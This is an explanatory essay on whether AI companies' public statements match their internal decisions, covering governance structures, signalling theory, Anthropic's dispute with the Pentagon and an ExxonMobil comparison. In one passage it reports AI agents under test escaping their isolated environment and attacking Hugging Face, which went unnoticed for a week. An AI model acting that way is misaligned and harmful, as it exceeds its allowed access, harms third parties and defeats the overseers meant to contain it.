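# Do AI companies' public statements reflect their internal decisions, and how can outsiders tell?

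## Who decides, who speaks, and what it means for the two to match

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are among the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their leaders often discuss these systems in safety policies, interviews, testimony to lawmakers and long essays about what they fear and how they plan to respond. The decisions (when to train a larger model, how much testing is enough, whether to hold back a release) happen in meetings that outsiders do not attend. Regulators, journalists, courts and the companies' own employees keep asking how closely the public statements match these decisions. To answer that, they first need to know who in each company has the power to decide.

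### Who holds the power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which sells shares like any other corporation but whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time, although it owns only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general required, as conditions of the restructuring, that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee be able to halt a model's release even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it, and that the Group's directors not consider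 stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. When the company listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the founders kept control through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the Trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. It is not entirely clear who would prevail if the founders and the Trust disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's share prospectus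 closely for his newsletter, thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so it answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It has done so more directly since August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and best-known voice, stepped down as chief executive and became the lab's chair (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over Pichai because they together hold just over half of the shareholder votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both as board nominees alongside him.

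Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders can object but cannot outvote him. Activists tried for years to bring children's safety before Meta's annual meetings while the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

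SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Musk's AI company. It merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of the insiders' class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that he could elect a majority of the board.

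These arrangements affect how much weight a leader's statements deserve. When Zuckerberg or Musk announces what his company will do, he is also the one who decides, though nobody can hold him to it if he changes his mind. At Google the two roles have become more separate. Pichai explained the August change in an email to staff, which Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* summarised. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements and could now give his full attention to shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most tasks. Hassabis still advises on models and research, but he no longer runs the lab day to day, even though he is the person the public is most likely to hear on where AI is heading.

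Formal authority can also mislead outsiders about who decides. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Five days later he had his job back and directors who had removed him were resigning, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

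Critics doubt that the balance has shifted much since. According to the critical campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone dedicated to that oversight. Trial testimony provides some evidence against the critics' view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback.

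### A company is not one mind

Phrases such as "OpenAI believes" or "Anthropic promised" are convenient but slightly false, because several people typically shape a company's statement. A statement about the safety of a new model typically begins with the researchers who ran the tests. Lawyers remove or soften whatever might create a liability, communications staff shorten the text and decide what goes first, and an executive signs off. The order varies, and outsiders rarely see the drafts. Each of these people wants something different from the text, and they may disagree about whether it is true.

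Some of that disagreement becomes public. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Both men held senior posts and knew the internal facts. Anyone asking what OpenAI thought about safety that month has to decide whose view counts, and Altman's was the one that counted for predicting the company's next decision.

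At other times a company has not made up its mind. In October 2026, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report in The Information, Altman described to his staff three possible futures for the control of advanced AI. The first was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the second was a joint project of the leading laboratories, modelled on the physics centre CERN. In the third, which he reportedly mentioned for completeness, one developer gets so far ahead that it cuts off everyone else's computing power. OpenAI's leaders meant to settle on a position within a year, and Altman complained that there were almost no workable proposals for limiting the speed of development.

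On November 30 OpenAI published an essay proposing limits of its own. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay called for a cap on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of capability. The byline listed Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI. A reader cannot tell from the essay whether the company settled its view in the intervening weeks or is still debating it and its two top executives spoke first.

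### Four kinds of statement

Many quarrels over whether a company "lied" come from treating all its statements as the same sort of thing. It helps to separate four.

**Descriptions of practice** report what the company does or has just done. In the November essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anyone allowed to see the computer logs could confirm whether the pause happened. The size of the disadvantage is more open to argument.

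**Promises** commit the speaker to future conduct. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise has no date or measure, and Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough. When OpenAI restructured, it promised that a second Foundation director would leave the Group's board within a year and serve only the Foundation, which is much easier for outsiders to check.

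**Forecasts** concern what will happen in the world. "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles," Amodei told prospective investors in a video quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The "if" makes the forecast compatible with almost any outcome, because if the miracles don't arrive, the failure can be attributed to not having done it right.

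**Statements of belief or value** express what the speaker thinks or cares about. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he believed an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on safety research. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI gave a starker example in its November essay, writing that it would prefer to go without superintelligence if getting it meant giving up human control over the future.

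These kinds of statement are easy to confuse. Amodei's belief that the industry should slow down is not a promise that Anthropic will slow down by itself, and Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that it would not. Someone who took the September essay for a promise would think the company was going back on its word, while someone who took it for a belief would see a company that wants a rule for everybody but won't follow it alone. The listing-day remark is harder to excuse this way, since "we will" is the language of a promise.

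### Three tests

*Accuracy* is whether a statement correctly describes what the company is doing or knows at the time. *Sincerity* is whether the person making the statement believes it or intends to do what it says. *Follow-through* is whether later decisions match what the company said. A statement can meet one of these standards and fail another, though people tend to use the word "honest" for all three.

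A sincere statement can be inaccurate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after a week, when Hugging Face had already made the attack public. An OpenAI employee who told a reporter that week that the company's models were safely contained would have been honest but wrong.

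A sincere promise can also fail. Altman had helped design the structure under which OpenAI's directors owed no duty to raise profits, so that the company could build powerful AI away from market pressure. That arrangement gave way in five days once investors and staff pushed, which could have happened even if everyone involved in designing it had been sincere.

Conversely, a company may keep a promise whatever its motives. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is a safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and later advised the US government. Because he would attend the Group's meetings only as a non-voting observer, his appointment met OpenAI's commitment to a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* put the appointment about six weeks ahead of the deadline and described it as a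 suspected public-relations move amid the uproar over Hugging Face. Whether or not that suspicion is right, OpenAI kept its promise. But the attorney general of California had written the requirement into the restructuring agreement, so OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of what the directors wanted.

An accurate description can also leave a false impression. "The Foundation controls OpenAI Group" is legally true, because the Foundation can appoint and dismiss the directors. But a reader who knows only that will picture one set of people supervising another, when most of them are the same people. OpenAI discloses the overlap in *Our structure*, which lists the shared directors and says the arrangement avoids "fragmented governance". The short description is misleading when it appears without that information, as it did at the foot of the announcement about Christiano, which asserts the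 Foundation's control and omits how many directors the two boards share. Publishing true information that favours the speaker and withholding the rest is called *selective disclosure*, and it is more common than outright falsehood, if only because it is much safer for the speaker.

The tests apply differently to each kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Accuracy | Sincerity | Follow-through |
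|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The main test; internal records can settle it | Did the speaker know otherwise? | Applies only if the practice is meant to continue |
| Promise | Applies to any claim about steps already under way | Did the speaker intend to keep it? | The main test, and the easiest for outsiders if the promise has a date |
| Forecast | Does it match what the company knows, such as its own projections? | Is it the speaker's real estimate? | Does the company plan and spend as if it expected this? |
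| Belief or value | Applies only to facts mentioned along the way | The main test, and the hardest to run | Do decisions reflect the belief when acting on it is expensive? |

### Who needs to know, and where they can look

Regulators rely on companies' statements more in AI than in most industries. In *The LLM Public Offering*, Jia notes that drugs need approval from a federal agency before sale, while AI developers face no comparable gatekeeper. As of October 2026, the US government was still relying on voluntary checks of new models before release. But some company statements now have legal force. Under a California law, SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the framework it published to comply with the law, which also gives it a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework, from May 2026, is narrower than OpenAI's older safety policy.

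Investors in these companies have money at stake but little power. The buyers of Anthropic's shares invested $81.3 billion and cannot outvote the founders, and the company warned them that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. How often they should expect this to happen depends on how seriously Anthropic's leaders take what they say about safety.

Employees choose where to work partly because of such statements, and they are usually the first to notice when practice differs. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. In October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, some remaining staff reportedly came to doubt the company's safety strategy.

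People outside the companies bear the consequences of these decisions without having agreed to them. Reuters reporters noted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but was hacked anyway.

All of them have the same six kinds of source to draw on:

1. Public talk: interviews, essays, blog posts and published policies. It is plentiful, and the speaker chooses all of it.
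2. Court documents, including internal emails that a lawsuit forces a company to hand over.
3. Leaks, resignations and whistleblowers, who know the inside and have reasons of their own for speaking.
4. Records of conduct, such as what a company released, when, after what testing, and what it lobbied for.
5. Statements made under legal penalty, above all the documents that companies file before they sell shares.
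6. Outside investigation, in which evaluators or auditors examine a company's models and practices for themselves.

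## What makes a statement informative

An outsider learns something from a company's statement only if the company would have been less likely to make it had the truth been different. AI developers will say they take safety seriously whether or not they do, so outsiders learn little from the claim. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants, sellers and governments, and their results apply fairly well to AI companies.

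### When free words inform

*Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. Most of what executives say in interviews fits this definition. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that listeners can still learn from cheap talk, and that they can learn more when their interests are closer to the speaker's.

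A statement is easiest to trust when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a game in which one player sees how a coin landed and sends the other a message, and both win if the second player correctly identifies the result. Neither gains from misleading the other, so even players with no common language eventually develop one. An AI company that tells its business customers it will retire a model in March is in a similar position. Customers can believe it because their being unprepared would cause problems for the company too.

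Crawford and Sobel were more interested in cases where the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose a company knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator, who thinks every value equally likely, will allow the model as much freedom as its safety justifies. The company would always like 0.1 more freedom than that. It can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would add a little each time and the regulator would learn to discount it. In Crawford and Sobel's simplest case, the company can credibly say only whether safety is above or below 0.3. "Below" narrows the possibilities far more than "above" does. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more freedom than the model's safety justified, no message would help the regulator.

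There is reason to pay more attention to an admission that hurts the speaker than to a reassurance. But it is often hard to tell whether an AI company's statement hurt the company, because the same words reach several audiences. A warning that a model is dangerously capable, for example, may alarm a regulator and impress an investor.

### Costs that an insincere company would avoid

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell which applicants are able. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to the employer and others are worth 1, and a year of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for able workers and 1 for others. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else, only the able workers gain by studying (they end up with 2 minus 0.75, which is more than 1, while the others would end up with 2 minus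 1.5, which is less). Education then separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing, because it takes less effort for able workers.

The same condition applies to a company that wants people to believe in its good intentions. If being believed is worth B, an act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only when a sincere company would lose less than B by doing it and an insincere company would lose more than B. An expensive television campaign about safety fails this test because it costs both kinds of company the same, and a rich company can afford it whatever it intends. A *costly signal*, then, is a statement or act that makes the sender give something up, either immediately or if it later backs down, so that an insincere sender would be less likely to send it.

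In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of signal that governments send about their intentions, tying their hands and sinking costs. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief on AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four kinds.

*Tying hands* means making a commitment that hurts the sender only if the sender breaks it. OpenAI's promise of a second director who serves only the Foundation is an example, because keeping it was easy and breaking it would have caused trouble with California's attorney general.

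*Sunk costs* are those the sender incurs at the outset, whatever happens later. OpenAI's September pause is an example, because the company can't recover the lost time. But a sunk cost is a poor signal if outsiders can't see it, and they have only OpenAI's word for how much it lost.

*Installment costs* are spread over time. Imbrie and his co-authors count Anthropic's early decision to keep its chatbot Claude off the market as an example, because the company kept forgoing revenue for as long as it waited.

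*Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Google DeepMind pays for interpretability research, which studies how its models arrive at their outputs. If the research makes Google's products more reliable, the company recovers the money. That weakens the signal, because a company with little interest in safety might fund the same research.

All four have a practical limit. Rosenstock notes that companies can send some signals without changing much of what they do, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with competitive success. The most informative acts are therefore the ones companies have most reason to avoid, and some sincere companies will avoid them too. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that signals can be unintentional, and that companies may think about the costs of signaling differently than governments do.

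### When silence counts against the speaker

In theory, selective disclosure, where a company publishes only its good results, should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose five developers' models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on an audited safety test. Each developer may publish its score or stay silent, but none can fake it. If all stay silent, the public assumes the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. The average of the remaining three is now 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and only the one with 10 stays silent. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it implies that a sensible listener should treat a missing result as a bad one.

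The argument depends on several conditions that AI companies often fail to meet. Listeners must be able to verify what a company publishes, or the developer with 10 will announce 90. They must know that the company has the information, since a firm that never ran a test has no result to withhold (though it may be worth asking why it didn't run one). Publishing must also carry little risk. A detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would help people trying to build one, and a frank account of a past failure may be used against the company in a lawsuit. Listeners must also notice that information is missing, and the company must care what they conclude.

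Silence is suspicious when a company has stopped publishing something, when its rivals publish the same thing without harm, or when a summary would reveal nothing dangerous. Silence is much less suspicious when the company doesn't have the information. For example, Anthropic could not see the prompts that the US military typed into Claude, so it could not have reported on them.

### How far to move

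The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on all this. It is how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, takes a simple form when the belief is written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose we start with a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company sincerely means to put safety first. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would sign a pledge that requires no sacrifice, signing it multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and raises the estimate to about 51%. If the company instead does something that requires a sacrifice, which 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of insincere ones would do, the odds become 6 to 1 and the estimate rises to about 86%. The table also gives the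 estimates for when the company does *not* do these things, and for a sceptic who starts at 10%.

| What the company does | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting at 50% | Estimate, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the free pledge | 1.06 | 51% | 11% |
| Declines the free pledge | 0.50 | 33% | 5% |
| Does the costly act | 6.00 | 86% | 40% |
| Does not do the costly act | 0.44 | 31% | 5% |

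These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often insincere AI companies sign pledges. But whenever almost every company signs, signing provides almost no reassurance, while refusing is a reason for concern. The last column also shows why people can still reasonably disagree after seeing the same costly act. The act makes the sceptic much less doubtful, but they still think the company is probably insincere.

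The denominator of the ratio is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on what else could have led a company to do the same thing, and how likely that is.

### Two chatbot releases

In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner made an early attempt to read AI companies this way. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a *system card*, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. They thought the card had largely failed as a signal of commitment to safety, because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors that overshadowed it. They judged Anthropic more favorably because it had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product. In their view, Anthropic gave up revenue to avoid adding to the rush.

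Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the brief came out in October 2023, and a month later she was one of the directors who fired Altman. Criticising a company she helped oversee was awkward, so the criticism resembles a costly signal in some ways, but she might have found it less awkward than most directors would if she was already at odds with Altman. She wrote the brief as a CSET researcher, and her two co-authors were not on the board. The release dates are public, so a reader can check the comparison without trusting her.

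A more serious problem is that a company with no scruples might also have waited if it was short of computing power or thought its chatbot wasn't ready. The delay should therefore have a lower likelihood ratio than the brief's account suggests.

Anthropic's later record is mixed. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, but withheld the model from general release, a decision much like the first one in *The Deferral Trap*. Selected partners got access first so that they could repair their software. This was consistent with the 2023 reading, although restricting a hacking tool also protects its maker from blame and advertises how powerful the tool is. By June, however, Anthropic had released newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to customers, so anyone who took the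 Claude delay to mean that it would stay behind its competitors was wrong. For OpenAI, Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" fits the brief's doubts, while the September 2026 pause, if it went as OpenAI described, counts against them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why a genuine signal can fail to predict conduct. The paper is about how the United States might reassure its adversaries, but both reasons apply to companies. In a *power shift*, the sender grows stronger, and a sacrifice that looked large when it was weak may look trivial next to what it could now gain. In a *type shift*, the sender's aims change because new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. When Anthropic held back Claude, it was a small start-up with no chatbot business to lose, so its behaviour then is fairly weak evidence of how it will act now that investors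 value it at around $2 trillion.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A larger and more recent test began in March 2025, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using versions of Claude built for national security work under a contract. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

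On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

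Hegseth formalised the designation in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November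 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the designation upheld in Washington remains in force.

Neither judge's opinion rests on a finding that Anthropic was insincere. Katsas wrote that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but this settles little because the court didn't need to decide the question of motive.

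Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, and government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The indirect loss could have been much larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a government contract.

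Anthropic had a strong incentive to forecast large losses in court, and much of the harm it forecast has not happened. In March, Lin blocked the measures before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But how strong a signal Anthropic's own refusal sent depends on the cost its leaders expected on February 26, when Hegseth had threatened the company and no injunction protected it. They probably expected to lose a good deal more than the company has lost so far.

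Anthropic may have gained from refusing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, accused the company in a memo of using the talks for its own public relations, and Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling". Amodei did publish a long essay on AI and surveillance in January, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times in February, while the talks were still going on. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as did 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. Goodwill among engineers at rival companies is valuable to a firm that competes to hire them, though there seems to be no public estimate of what it was worth. If Anthropic's leaders expected the company to gain more than it lost, a company with no convictions about surveillance might have refused too.

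Some of the record counts against that explanation. Amodei gave Michael similar reasons in private emails and in public, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On March 4, after the formal designation, the two men were still exchanging contract drafts, and Michael wrote that they were "very close". A company that mainly wanted a public fight would have had little reason to seek a deal in private.

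Hegseth said that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations. As evidence, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On the government's account, the quarrel was about who decides, and Anthropic's refusal is evidence that it wanted control.

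The two courts weighed this differently. The appeals majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might train later versions of Claude to refuse tasks the department considered lawful. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and she noted that the government had backed away from its claim that the company could interfere with models already in use. The department had strong reason to put any better evidence in its file, so it seems fair to count the lack of it against the department. Michael has also described Anthropic's limits on Claude more broadly than the court record does, saying on CNBC that the company bars it from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

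The refusal is good evidence that in February 2026 Anthropic's leaders would risk a large loss to keep two limits in a contract. Even if the government's reading is right, they cared a great deal about those limits. The refusal is much weaker evidence of how the company will behave on other matters, such as whether it would slow down while a competitor pulled ahead. During the same standoff, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to delay risky AI, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

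The refusal also cannot show whether the limits worked while they were in force. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and Anthropic could not have checked for itself whether that use stayed within the two limits.

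## How words and decisions come apart inside a company

A company's words and decisions can differ for at least six reasons, only one of which involves lying, so how much a broken promise should count against the company depends on what else could have caused it.

### Six ways a gap can open

The best-studied way this happens is *decoupling*, the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily practice. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. A company might set up an ethics committee, for instance, because respectable companies have one. The structure brings legitimacy and resources but may get in the way of the work, so the organisation relaxes its coordination and control, and practice diverges from the formal structure without anyone having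 to plan it. The typical sign is a policy with no staff, budget or deadline. If the OpenAI Foundation really employs nobody dedicated to overseeing the company, as its critics suspect, that would be a sign of this kind.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second form of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). A company can carry out its policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's purpose, because the policy was poorly suited to it. This happens most where outsiders struggle to see what a company does or to measure the results, as they generally do with AI safety testing. A developer could run every test in its safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for) and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing. Outsiders would then see that the developer had complied with its policy,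 even though the policy had failed to prevent the harm.

Companies sometimes decouple their words from their actions deliberately. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, some of the gaps were intentional and others emerged without anyone planning them.

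Companies also tell different audiences different things. Investors ask about growth and regulators ask about risk, and both may get true answers. Amodei's hopeful pitch to investors and his essay on the risk of disaster, both from the same autumn, are compatible, but someone who knew only one would have a lopsided idea of what he thinks. Outsiders can often find this kind of gap easily by comparing public texts from the same period, which differ in emphasis more than in fact.

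Sometimes a company makes a public statement before its leaders agree. The statement then reflects the view of whoever drafted it, or is vague enough for everyone to accept. OpenAI's leaders were in roughly this position in October 2026, when they had not yet agreed on who should control advanced AI. Signs of such disagreement include contradictory remarks by executives and statements that avoid the disputed point. The company's words and decisions diverge later, when it settles the question and one side loses.

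A company can also change its plans after making an accurate and sincere statement. Outsiders can recognize this when earlier documents match the statement, later ones do not, and something happened in between, such as a rival's release or the arrival of a new chief executive. Anthropic left a similar trace when it rewrote its pledge to delay risky AI, since anyone can compare the old text with the new. A company that changes its plans without updating its statement is in a worse position, because it starts to mislead people.

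Lawyers and communications staff can widen the difference between what a company says and what it decides just by editing the text, without changing any decision. For example, a researcher might write that a model helped with a dangerous task in three trials out of ten, and the published version might mention "limited" assistance. The clearest evidence of such editing is in the drafts, but the finished text may also show signs of it, such as stock phrases that recur across documents, or "we aim to" where an engineer would have given a number.

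The last possibility is deliberate deception, in which someone knows the truth and tries to make an audience believe something else. The best evidence is a document written before the statement that shows the person who approved the statement knew the truth, especially if it also records what the audience was supposed to think.

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company's actions differ from its statements just by comparing the two. Suppose a company promises to test every model for a month before release, then releases one after a week. The people who schedule releases may not have known about the policy. The company may have promised customers a launch date that conflicted with the month of testing it promised regulators. The executives may never have agreed on a month, or may have changed their minds after a rival's launch. An editor may have cut "where possible" from the draft. Or the chief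 executive may have known all along that the model would get only a week.

### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

Outsiders usually need internal documents to tell these explanations apart, and documents from a few industries have become public. In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News published Exxon documents showing that its scientists had studied global warming since the 1970s. ExxonMobil accused the press of distorting its record, posted some of the documents and a list of its scientists' publications, and invited the public to read everything and decide. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

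The two Harvard researchers assembled 187 documents: 32 internal documents, nearly all from before 1990; 101 publications from ExxonMobil's own list; 18 other public documents; and 36 *advertorials*, which are paid advertisements laid out like editorials, from the opinion page of The New York Times between 1989 and 2004. One researcher read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each document, and more where necessary, and marked passages that accepted or questioned the claim that global warming is real and human-caused. These marks determined the document's overall position. As a check, both researchers separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

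Because the early evidence left room for doubt, the study excused doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether people were the cause in documents up to 1995. Those were the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. The percentages below cover only documents that took a position.

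| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Expressed doubt, alone or with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 17% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 34% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 88% |

Most of the advertorials in the last column expressed doubt and nothing else (81% of those with a position).

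The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, 17% plainly accept human-caused warming, 61% mix acceptance with doubt and 22% express only doubt. The 61% figure probably describes the documents better than the 80%. In a 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm it by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Much like other climate scientists at the time, they expected warming but had not yet seen it. The advertorials expressed only the doubt. In 1997, two years after the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate, Mobil told Times readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

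About 64% of the advertorials also expressed doubt that the world could limit warming at an acceptable cost, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Twenty-four of the documents, none of them advertorials, mentioned *stranded assets*, the fuel reserves that a company might have to leave in the ground if governments restricted emissions.

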